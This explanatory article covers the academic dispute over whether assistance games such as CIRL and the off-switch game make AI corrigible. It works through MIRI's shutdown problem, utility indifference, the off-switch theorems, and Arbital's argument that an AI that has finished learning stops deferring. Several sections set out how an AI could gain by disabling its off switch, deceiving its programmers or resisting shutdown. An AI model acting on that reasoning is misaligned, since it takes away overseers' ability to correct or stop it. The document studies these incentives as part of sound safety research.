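# Corrigibility critiques of assistance games and the dispute over what they targeted

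## What are assistance games, and what is corrigibility?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing, at the start, what the person wants. The machine must learn this from the person's words and actions, and it does well only to the extent that the person does. Corrigibility, which designers might want in any machine, is the disposition to accept shutdown and correction, even when the designers have made mistakes in building it. Since 2016 researchers have disagreed about how much corrigibility an assistance game can provide, with the argument mostly between people associated with two organisations.

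Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) developed assistance games. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded CHAI there with colleagues in 2016. CHAI (2022) says it aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems, which people can still control even when the systems make decisions as well as people do or better. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formulated the corrigibility problem and the main objections to CHAI's approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 under another name, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. In 2024 MIRI said it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research.

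### Why a machine with a fixed goal would resist the off switch

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. When the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea from seventeenth-century theology to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising some utility function. AI researchers adopted this approach in what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

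Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it does not, and there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong and disabling the switch doesn't itself reduce utility, the robot's expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it first. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes up Russell's line for this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* extends this reasoning to argue that the same robot has a reason to Taser the other customers in Starbucks.

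In this literature, saying that an agent has a "reason" or "incentive" to do something means only that doing it scores higher than an alternative under the agent's own utility function. Suppose an agent that maximises one function learns that its programmers meant to install a different one. Correcting the mistake would score worse under the current function than leaving it in place, so the agent has a reason to prevent the correction, by deceiving the programmers if that works.

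### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent that never has a reason to resist correction. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety equipment, or at least report the fault, and it preserves the programmers' power to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other systems. They did not think it was enough to restrain an agent that already has a motive to resist, because a program that searches for ways around its restraints seemed dangerous to them even if its designers expect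 the search to fail.

Since that is a lot to formalise at once, they studied a small piece of it, an agent with a shutdown button. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a later critique that MIRI funded, lists the conditions they set. A corrigible system should have:

- an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
- no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- no incentive to press the button itself;
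- an incentive to create subagents (further programs or machines that act for it) only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

Soares and colleagues' fifth condition was that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Without this condition, an idle machine could qualify by satisfying the other four.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has a utility function N, possibly containing mistakes, for normal work and a second function S that rewards shutting down. The two are hard to combine. If the agent simply switches from N to S when someone presses the button, it will compare in advance how much utility it expects from each. Suppose the coffee robot expects a utility of 10 from carrying on. If shutting down gives it a utility of 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting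 down gives it 50, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

The remedy they examined is utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had introduced it with a guard whose finger rests on a detonator: a capable AI would take control of the detonator or the guard, unless something made it indifferent. In the 2015 version, an agent whose button someone has pressed receives S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

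f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

E is the expected value given whatever follows the bar. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so the agent values a press and no press equally. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that beforehand it will not sacrifice any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

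Unfortunately, the same proof implies that the agent will not sacrifice anything to preserve its shutdown behaviour either. The paper's example is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command would delay the agent even for a moment, it leaves the feature out, so the condition on subagents fails completely.

The agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5, but it could first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. After a press, the correction gives the agent whatever value it would have expected without one. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so that value is 10. The agent then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares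 and colleagues left the shutdown problem open and allowed that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

MIRI's paper *Corrigibility* also considers, and rejects in two paragraphs, the idea that CHAI later built on, an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. Such an agent can seem to change its preferences as it learns, the paper argues, but it will still resist correction when the programmers find a mistake in the rule by which it learns. For example, a system instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans does not know what satisfies people, so it has a reason to investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It has no reason to let anyone turn it off to stop it drugging people. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2014), about twenty months before the first paper on assistance games, so the objection is older than the proposal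 it was later used against.

### A robot that makes coffee for somebody else

The Berkeley proposal grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from somebody's behaviour. A reward function scores each step, and the total over time serves as the utility. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then finishing his doctorate under Russell and others, described the problem with naive use of the technique in an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk. Suppose a robot watches a person get up, wash their face and get a coffee. If it infers the person's reward function and optimises it as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A useful robot would instead have the coffee ready the next day while the person is still washing.

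In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a game of the same name, usually shortened to CIRL, for two players, a human and a robot. A CIRL game specifies the possible states of the world (here, a kitchen), the actions open to each player, how those actions change the state, a set of possible reward functions, the probabilities of the different starting points, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. At the start, one reward function is drawn at random from the set. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees which function was drawn. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward, which is the human's. If this person likes coffee at seven, both players score when a cup is on the table at seven, and neither scores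 if the robot keeps the cup for itself.

Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, even though neither is an explicit goal. The person may show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The robot may ask what a button on the machine does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not model this teaching and questioning, because it assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as if nobody were watching.

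CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game. An assistance game is any model in which a human and an AI both try to maximize the human's utility function, but only the human knows it at the start. Russell mentions versions with several people or robots, with people who act irrationally, and with people who do not know their own preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the pair always has a best way to play in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state of the world and the probabilities the robot currently gives to the possible reward functions. Everything it has learned about the person affects its choices through those probabilities, so its choices depend heavily on how it arrives at them.

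### Prior, human model and misspecification

The robot's prior is the probability it assigns to each possible utility function before it observes anything. Suppose it considers a person equally likely to want coffee or tea. The robot also needs a human model (some sources say "observation model"), which is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. It might assume that someone who wants coffee reaches for the coffee tin on 90 mornings out of 100, and that someone who wants tea does so by mistake on 20.

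On the first morning the person reaches for the coffee tin. The robot updates on this evidence by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of that action under the hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The probability of coffee becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If the person reaches for the coffee tin again on the second morning, it rises to 95%.

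A lopsided prior need not do lasting harm. Under the same assumptions, a robot that starts out giving coffee a probability of only 10% will reach 91% after three such mornings. Further observation may not correct misspecification, which is an error in the prior, in the human model or in the list of things that can matter. For example, if the prior gives decaffeinated coffee a probability of zero, no number of mornings can raise it, because updating multiplies the prior probability and zero times anything is zero.

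If the robot's model of the human is wrong, more evidence can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the person prefers tea but takes coffee on nine mornings out of ten because the tea is on a high shelf. The robot's figure of 20 in 100 is then badly wrong, and as the mornings pass, the robot becomes more confident that the person prefers coffee. Russell gives a similar example from chess, in which a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might well conclude that a player who makes a losing move wanted to lose.

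An error in the list of things that can matter is harder for the robot to detect. If the reward functions it considers differ only over drinks, none of them penalizes waking the baby with a coffee grinder at six, so the robot has no hypothesis that explains the parent's distress. Carey makes the general point that with a wrong prior or a wrong set of reward functions, the robot's probabilities may not move towards the truth, however much it observes.

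### The question in dispute

Within months, CHAI's researchers applied the model to the off switch. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot uncertain about a rational person's utility has a reason to let that person switch it off. This is usually called deference, which means leaving a decision, especially the decision to shut down, to the human. They added that their results "argue that a CIRL formulation naturally leads to corrigible incentives". Critics answered that the robot's reason to defer disappears once it has learned all it can, or if its model of human values is wrong.

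The two camps used "corrigible" somewhat differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described it as a term for agents that allow themselves to be switched off, and they credited Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper with showing that indifference is one way to create such agents. But Soares and colleagues had judged indifference unsatisfactory, and their definition also covered deception, broken safety equipment and the programmers' mistakes about how the agent should learn its goal. The off-switch paper left the effects of misspecification to future work. A proof that a robot with a correct model will accept shutdown is much weaker than a guarantee that it will do so even when its designers got the model wrong. The critics showed that this guarantee fails, which raises the question of whether the proponents had claimed it.

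## What did the off-switch theorem prove, and what did its authors claim?

When Russell spoke to other AI researchers about catastrophic risk in the mid-2010s, they often replied that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that this reply was one reason for writing *The Off-Switch Game*. He and his co-authors thought it was clear that a machine with a task has a reason to keep itself running, but other researchers weren't recognising this. He also wanted to bring the ideas in MIRI's corrigibility paper into assistance games. *The Off-Switch Game* dates from November 2016, and a revised version appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017.

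### Why an ordinary reward function fails

Hadfield-Menell gave an earlier talk, *The Off Switch*, at a colloquium that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute co-hosted. The talk began with a problem for the designer, who builds an off switch because she can't tell in advance whether she will want to turn the robot off. But to write an ordinary reward function she has to decide in advance, because the function must give one number to shutting down and another to carrying on.

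As with the coffee robot and its shutdown button, the robot then gains by securing the outcome with the higher number, because leaving the switch alone gives it only an average of the two. It has no preference only if the numbers are equal, the indifference that Soares and colleagues had examined. Hadfield-Menell concluded that with almost any reward function the robot in this problem is "either useless or dangerous".

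A press of the switch gives such a robot no information, because the press is equally likely whether or not the robot is about to do something harmful. A robot would have a reason not to disable the switch if people tended to press it when carrying on would be bad and the robot didn't already know when that was.

### The game and the incentive to wait

The off-switch game has a single round. A robot is considering an action, such as clearing out a person's kitchen cupboards. It can act at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The person knows the action's utility to them, U, but the robot doesn't. If either of them switches the robot off, the utility is 0.

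In the model, waiting represents leaving the off switch working, and acting at once represents bypassing it. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the model had to include a way to bypass oversight because the aim was to measure a system's incentive to do so.

The incentive to wait, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of utility U go ahead. The first term is the utility the robot expects if it waits. The second is the utility it expects from acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is higher.

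Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the person wants the cupboards cleared, which would be worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that it would throw away things the person needs, which would be worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The incentive to wait is 8 − 4 = 4.

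Russell's (2017) workshop slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, compared this result to the standard result in decision theory that the value of information is never negative. Someone choosing under uncertainty can't expect to lose by getting free information first, because they can always ignore it. If the robot had a gauge showing the true utility of clearing the cupboards, it would act when the gauge showed +10 and switch itself off when it showed −20, so its expected utility would be 8. The gauge would be worth 4 to the robot, the same as waiting for a rational person.

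Unlike the value of information, though, the incentive to wait can be negative, because a robot that waits lets the person decide and must accept the result even if the person chooses badly. A robot that reads a gauge still makes the decision itself and can disregard a reading it distrusts.

### When the person is rational

Theorem 1 assumes that the person allows the action when its utility is above zero and stops it when it is below zero. The robot's incentive to wait is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

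The proof is short. Waiting is better than acting at once because it avoids the harm in the bad cases, which is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. Waiting is better than switching off because it keeps the benefit in the good cases, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts, and both are positive as long as the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell treated the first amount as the robot's incentive to be corrigible and the second as its incentive to be functional. He wanted both because a machine that immediately turns itself off is useless, "except perhaps as a novelty item", according to the abstract posted by the Future of Humanity Institute.

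Within this model, the result improves on indifference. Soares and colleagues' indifferent agent would give up nothing to keep its off switch working, while the robot with the cupboards would give up anything worth less than 4. The robot therefore has a reason to repair a broken switch, at least while it expects to need the person's verdict.

The robot's probabilities can also be badly wrong without doing harm here. Suppose clearing the cupboards is certain to be a disaster, but the robot gives this a probability of only one in a thousand. It still has a small incentive to wait, and the person will stop it. The result depends on the robot being right that the person is rational, and on it giving the disaster a probability above zero.

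But the incentive can be very small. If the robot gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the harm it expects to avoid by waiting falls from 4 to 0.2. The basic game has no penalty for waiting. If waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5, the less certain robot would still wait, but the more certain one would not.

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain what an action is worth. Suppose it is sure that clearing the cupboards is worth 10. If the person is rational, she will certainly allow it, so acting and waiting are both worth 10. If she wrongly stops a good action one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 9.9, and the robot acts without her. If the robot is sure the action is worth −20, it does worse by waiting if there is any chance that she will allow it, so it switches itself off. Waiting is therefore optimal for such a robot only if the person is perfectly rational, and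 even then only tied for best. Critics later based their main objection on this case, because a robot that learns enough may become certain.

The authors knew from the start how demanding this condition was. According to the talk's abstract, a robot with no uncertainty about human preferences will be incorrigible or non-functional if the person is "even slightly suboptimal".

### When the person makes mistakes

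Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. For the robot that gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.2, waiting is now worth 8 − 12e. Acting is still worth 4, so the robot waits as long as the person is wrong less than a third of the time. The more confident robot, which gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.01, expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1e from waiting, so it stops waiting once the person's error rate reaches about 2%.

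Theorem 2 makes this trade-off exact for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². For such a distribution,

E[π(U) · U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

where π′ is the increase in the probability that the person allows the action for each small increase in its utility. The first term on the right is what waiting would be worth if the person's choice had nothing to do with the utility. The second is the extra value that comes from the person being more likely to allow better actions. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative gives the theorem's formula:

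Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that the person corrects the robot by overriding what it would otherwise have done. The person does this by pressing the switch if the robot's best guess is that the action is good, and by letting the action go ahead if its best guess is that the action is bad. The subtracted term is therefore what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a correction to lightning hitting the switch. The robot waits when the value of the person's judgement outweighs this loss.

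Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely interpret the average of π′ as a measure of the person's rationality. If the average is negative, the person tends to allow worse actions more readily, and the robot never gains by waiting.

The table below applies the formula to a robot that expects the action to be worth 4. When the standard deviation is 12, the mean and spread match those of the first cupboard example. The fallible person misjudges the action's utility by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 16, and allows the action if its utility looks positive to her.

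| Standard deviation of the robot's beliefs | The person | Value of her judgement | Loss from corrections | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Rational | 4.53 | 1.48 | 3.05 |
| 12 | Fallible | 2.82 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| 12 | Tosses a coin | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | Rational | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Fallible | 0.10 | 1.61 | −1.51 |

The same fallible person can stop the first robot but not the second, although both robots expect the same utility from the action. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell concluded that a robot stays corrigible only if its uncertainty grows with human error.

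Theorem 2 is less general than Theorem 1, which holds whatever the robot believes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original analysis of the error-prone human relied on "unrealistic normality and soft-max assumptions". Soft-max is a standard model of noisy choice, in which a person makes serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it to plot how the robot's choice changes with its uncertainty and the person's error rate.

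Their example of a robot that should not wait is an autonomous car with a toddler inside. The car is fairly sure that driving on is a good idea, and the toddler hitting the off switch is very little evidence about whether it is. In the formula, the value of the toddler's judgement is close to zero, so the car does better to keep control. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point about adults in his conversation with Filan, saying that a distracted person who suddenly takes over may drive worse than the car would by following its best guess.

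The same reasoning applies to anyone whose judgement the robot rates poorly enough, because the formula does not treat the robot's designers, or people with the authority to correct it, differently from anyone else. If a confident robot decides that its programmers are about as reliable as the toddler, it has the same reason to ignore them. Filan called this "calculated deference" and told Hadfield-Menell that it made him nervous, because the robot might be wrong about what he wanted or about how his actions related to his preferences.

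### Why designers can't simply add uncertainty

If uncertainty makes a robot wait, a designer might want to build in as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a model where a designer programs a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how much customers in general value the action, and the robot will receive one noisy signal of what this customer wants. The designer can keep the robot uncertain, and so strengthen its incentive to wait, by programming it to treat the signal as less reliable than it is.

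On average, the robot is most useful when it is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful to the customer.

The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it must also decide which one to propose. Suppose the person wants one of ten household jobs done and the robot has no idea which. It will propose a job and wait for approval, but nine times out of ten it will choose the wrong one and she will switch it off, which keeps her safe but leaves the job she wanted undone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred that creating incentives for human oversight will probably get harder as an AI's decisions become more complex.

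So they advised designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, writing that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. That advice limits the theorems' value as a safety measure, because a designer who follows it can't choose how strong the robot's incentive to wait will be. The strength depends on how much is left to learn and how well people make decisions, and either could leave it close to zero.

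### What the authors said they had shown

In their abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines which are suitably unsure of their objectives make for "safer designs". The theorems support this if "safer" means safer than a robot in the same game that takes its reward function for granted. The authors also say they wanted "to identify general trends", and describe the model as a one-shot decision problem. They make the more modest claim that systems with uncertain utility functions are a promising area for research.

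In discussing related work, the authors write that CIRL "naturally leads to corrigible incentives". Critics had most reason to take up this sentence, because it goes beyond the theorems in two ways. First, the off-switch game is a very small CIRL game, with a single decision and a single source of information, and the proofs don't show that the incentive survives in longer games. Second, the word "corrigible" covers more than the proofs do. The robot in the game has no way to deceive the person or build a subsystem, so the theorems can't show whether it would have a reason to do either.

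Hadfield-Menell knew MIRI's definition and quoted it in full on a slide in his earlier talk, so the two camps' different uses of the word don't fully explain this gap. The mathematics on the following slides deals only with whether the robot disables the switch, shuts itself down or leaves the choice to the person. The talk's goal, incentive schemes with "provable guarantees about the ability to shutdown the system", was also more ambitious than the paper's. In the talk's abstract, he offered "a design for a corrigible, yet functional, agent". A MIRI researcher in the audience could reasonably have taken this as a proposed solution to the problem that Soares and colleagues had left open.

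By 2021 Hadfield-Menell was describing the work differently. He told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He also described the off-switch game and MIRI's shutdown problem as very similar models with different assumptions about what an agent believes. In his reading, Soares and colleagues' agent can't learn anything more about utility, so indifference is the best anyone can do with it. The robot in the off-switch game can still learn from the person.

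Russell presented the argument to a wider audience in January 2017, in *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), the slides for a talk. He proposed that the robot should be uncertain about the true human objective. He then stated that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes, and concluded with the theorem that "it's in the robot's interest to allow it". The claim about when the human will switch the robot off assumes that the person is rational, though the slide doesn't label it as an assumption. Russell plainly didn't think real people were rational, since elsewhere in the slides he calls humans irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

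Russell presented the theorem as part of a longer programme. Researchers would define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. They would then move the framework "gradually towards reality". In his workshop slides from the same month, one current research topic was how to keep a margin of safety when the robot "may be unaware of some dimensions" of human utility. Critics would later press this problem, so Russell already knew about at least one kind of misspecification they raised and regarded it as unfinished work.

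The short version of the claim left most of this out. Russell's *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk from April 2017, describes the robot as "provably beneficial to the human", and his slides, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list this as a second theorem alongside the off-switch theorem. It follows easily in the one-round game. If the robot waits for a rational person, she gets either the utility of the action or 0, whichever is higher, so she can't end up worse off than if the robot had been off all along. The off-switch paper contains no such proof for a robot that acts many times among people who make mistakes.

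### The limitation the authors added in 2017

In the conclusion of the revised paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a limitation of their model. The robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. If the robot had other sources of information, they write, it might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

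In the cupboard example, suppose the robot can find out whether the person needs the things in the cupboards by reading her accurate diary. If it disables the switch, reads the diary and then decides, it acts in the good case and switches itself off in the bad one, for an expected value of 8. Waiting for a rational person is also worth 8, so the robot has no reason to prefer her decision to its own. If she chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, and the robot gains 1.2 by disabling the switch and reading the diary instead.

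This robot starts out just as uncertain as the one that waits, but it can now get the information without giving up the decision, as if it had the gauge from the earlier comparison. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to learn before it acts, but it gives the robot a reason to let a person decide only if no other way of learning is better. Outside the model there are nearly always other sources of information, since an AI could read what people write or watch what they do. The authors also left two related questions for future work: how the incentive changes when the robot makes a series of decisions, and what happens when its model is wrong.

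This warning was new in the revision. In the closing passage of the November 2016 version, the authors said they intended to study whether the robot has an incentive to manipulate the person, because she is its source of information about utility. They expected that the close link between their model and the value of information would "avoid incentives to mislead" her about her preferences. They also wrote that agents with uncertain utility functions "will accept or seek out human oversight". In the 2017 conclusion, the authors changed this to "have incentives to accept or seek out human oversight" and removed the sentence about misleading people.

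## Why would an AI that has finished learning stop deferring?

The robot that disables its switch, reads a diary and then decides for itself is an example of a broader objection to relying on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, lists three conditions for the off-switch result: the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated, the person is sufficiently rational, and the AI has no other sources of information.

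*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, sets out the general objection in detail. It is about "moral uncertainty", which here means an AI's uncertainty about its own utility function. An AI might defer to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could often do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal without them.

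### The case for accepting shutdown

Arbital starts with the argument in favour of deference. An AI considers three possible utility functions and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three, since otherwise the AI could aim for that outcome without knowing which function is right. The AI also believes that people know which function is right and will tend to do things that score fairly well under it.

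Arbital gives no numbers, but suppose a village asks an AI to lay out a field. The villagers want one of three things, an orchard, a football pitch or a swimming pond, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. The best version of what they want has a utility of 1, and either of the others has a utility of 0. If the AI guesses, its expected utility is about 0.33. It expects the same if it gives each use a third of the field, assuming a third of an orchard is worth a third as much as a whole one. If it shuts down, the villagers will do the work themselves, less skilfully, for a utility of 0.6. The AI is the better builder, but the villagers know what to build, so it prefers shutting down to guessing.

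Now suppose the AI has started on the orchard and sees the villagers walking towards its off switch. It infers that they don't want an orchard, which leaves the pitch and the pond with a probability of one half each. Building either one is now worth 0.5, and so is splitting the field between them. Shutting down is still worth 0.6. Arbital's condition for the AI to accept shutdown at this point is

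0.5 · U₂(c) + 0.5 · U₃(c) < 0.5 · U₂(v₂) + 0.5 · U₃(v₃)

U₂ and U₃ are the two remaining utility functions, and c is the AI's best compromise between them. v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve by themselves if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were right. In the village, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.6.

The condition can fail if the possible goals are easy to combine. If a half-sized pitch and a half-sized pond were each worth 0.8 of the full version, the AI would build both and ignore the villagers. In Arbital's example, an AI knows that the right goal is either paperclips or staples, and a universe with half of each would probably score better on average than anything people would do. The case for shutdown is stronger with a wider range of dissimilar goals. If the field had a hundred equally likely uses, a guess would be worth 0.01, while shutting down would still be worth 0.6.

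### Staying on to learn

Arbital then adds another option to the short list the AI has chosen from so far. The AI can avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about which utility function is right, and act on the result. In the village, it could keep itself running, find out what people want and build it properly. Suppose it expects to find the right answer and loses 0.05 of the utility to the delay.

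| What the AI does | Expected utility with three possible goals | Expected utility without the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the orchard | 0.33 | 0 |
| Builds the pitch | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Builds the pond | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Divides the field among the possible goals | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the work to the villagers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stays on, learns, then builds | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The villagers' only advantage was their knowledge, so the AI loses its reason to shut down if it can learn what they know while running. It doesn't have to learn perfectly. If it expects to identify the right goal with probability q, staying on is worth q − 0.05, which is more than 0.6 when q is above 0.65. A longer list of possible goals makes guessing worse but doesn't change this comparison, as long as the AI still expects to learn the answer.

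This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which covers a game where the robot has no other way to learn, but it counts against the further claim that an AI in an assistance game will naturally have corrigible incentives.

### Why the later update matters now

An AI might need decades to learn everything it can about human values, but it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it knows very little about them. It chooses between shutdown and staying on today, and 0.95 is what it expects today from a plan that it will carry out later. If the villagers switch it off this afternoon, it can't carry out the plan.

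The AI can form this preference before it knows which goal is right. If it learns that the villagers want a pitch, it will be able to build a better one than they could, and the same goes for a pond. So it expects to prefer acting by itself whatever it learns.

Arbital also gives a more general argument, which starts from the fact that people who update correctly can't predict which way their own probabilities will move on average. If they knew that tomorrow's evidence would take them from 50% to 90%, they should already be at 90% today. Suppose programmers can foresee that an AI will want to run things without human interference once it has seen all the evidence. An AI that predicts at least as well as they do can foresee this too, and will act as if it had already seen the evidence. Arbital suggests that an AI as capable as a very able person, and perhaps a less capable one, could reason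 this way.

The article concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with this kind of uncertainty will be as corrigible, or as incorrigible, as an AI that had the final utility function from the start. That is plausible for the decision about shutdown, but too strong for the AI's behavior as a whole. Uncertainty can make an AI cautious for a long time without making it willing to be turned off. For example, an AI that doesn't know whether people want a pitch or a pond has a reason, which an AI with a fixed goal lacks, to ask them and to avoid digging up the field in the meantime.

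### Why the obvious repairs fail

If a designer removed the option of learning by making the AI believe that it can't discover the right goal by watching people, the AI would also lose its reason to accept shutdown. It accepts shutdown only if it believes that people will act differently depending on which goal is right. For example, villagers who want an orchard must plant trees at some point, and villagers who want a pond must dig. The AI can learn the right goal from the same differences in behaviour that make shutdown attractive.

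Suppose instead that the villagers do the same thing whatever the right goal is. They might lay a lawn with a few fruit trees and a paddling pool, which is worth 0.6 under all three utility functions. The AI then learns nothing about the goal by watching them. But if one plan can do that well under all three, the AI can probably find a better one, perhaps worth 0.8, and it has no reason to let the villagers do the work.

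The designer could also give the AI uncertainty that no observation can resolve. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan a similar example, though he wasn't proposing it as a repair. A pattern of brain activity might reliably predict what a person does next. The pattern could be the person looking forward to ice cream, which is evidence of what they want, or the trigger for a tic they dislike and can't stop. Observation can't distinguish the two without some assumption about which kinds of activity count as wanting.

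Such uncertainty gives the AI no reason to defer if people's behaviour is unrelated to the right answer. It also stops affecting the AI's choices once the AI has nothing more to learn. In Arbital's example, the AI will then maximise the average

P(1) · U₁ + P(2) · U₂ + P(3) · U₃

where P(1), P(2) and P(3) are the probabilities it has left. These no longer change, so the average is itself a fixed utility function, and the AI has the same reasons to resist shutdown as any other agent with a fixed goal.

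Between these extremes, people's behaviour could be informative but hard to learn from. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people have to think hard to work out what they want and what kind of world they want to live in, which takes time and can cause psychological strain. The best solution to a CIRL game might therefore leave a person's utility function unidentified, even if the robot could identify it. In the village, an AI that expected to find the right goal only 60% of the time would value staying on at 0.55, and it would shut down. But a designer who relied on this would need the AI to remain a poor learner. If the AI stopped asking because further questions weren't worth the trouble, it would also be free to act on its best guess.

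Arbital suggests further research into making an AI believe that its reasoning about its goal is flawed in a way it can't correct. Programmers who shut down a faulty AI already believe this about it, since they expect it to reach a worse conclusion than they would even after using all the evidence. It is hard to make the AI believe this too, because when it sees the programmers approaching the off switch, it can treat their approach as more evidence, revise its conclusion and trust the revised version.

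The article compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. A corrigible AI might similarly need to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goal will be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital leaves open whether any decision theory can produce this. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes the same requirement, that an AI must not lose its understanding that it may be flawed as it learns. Gillen thinks it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs, but that building this into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

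### Right values, wrong values and the rule for learning

Whether people should worry about an AI that stops deferring depends on what it has learned. Arbital uses V for what people really value and T for the AI's utility function after it has learned all it can. If T matches V, the villagers get the pitch they wanted, and it is better than the one they would have built. Designers who could guarantee this match would not need corrigibility. Arbital says they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked, and could get it to be careful while learning just by telling it true facts, such as how fragile the world is.

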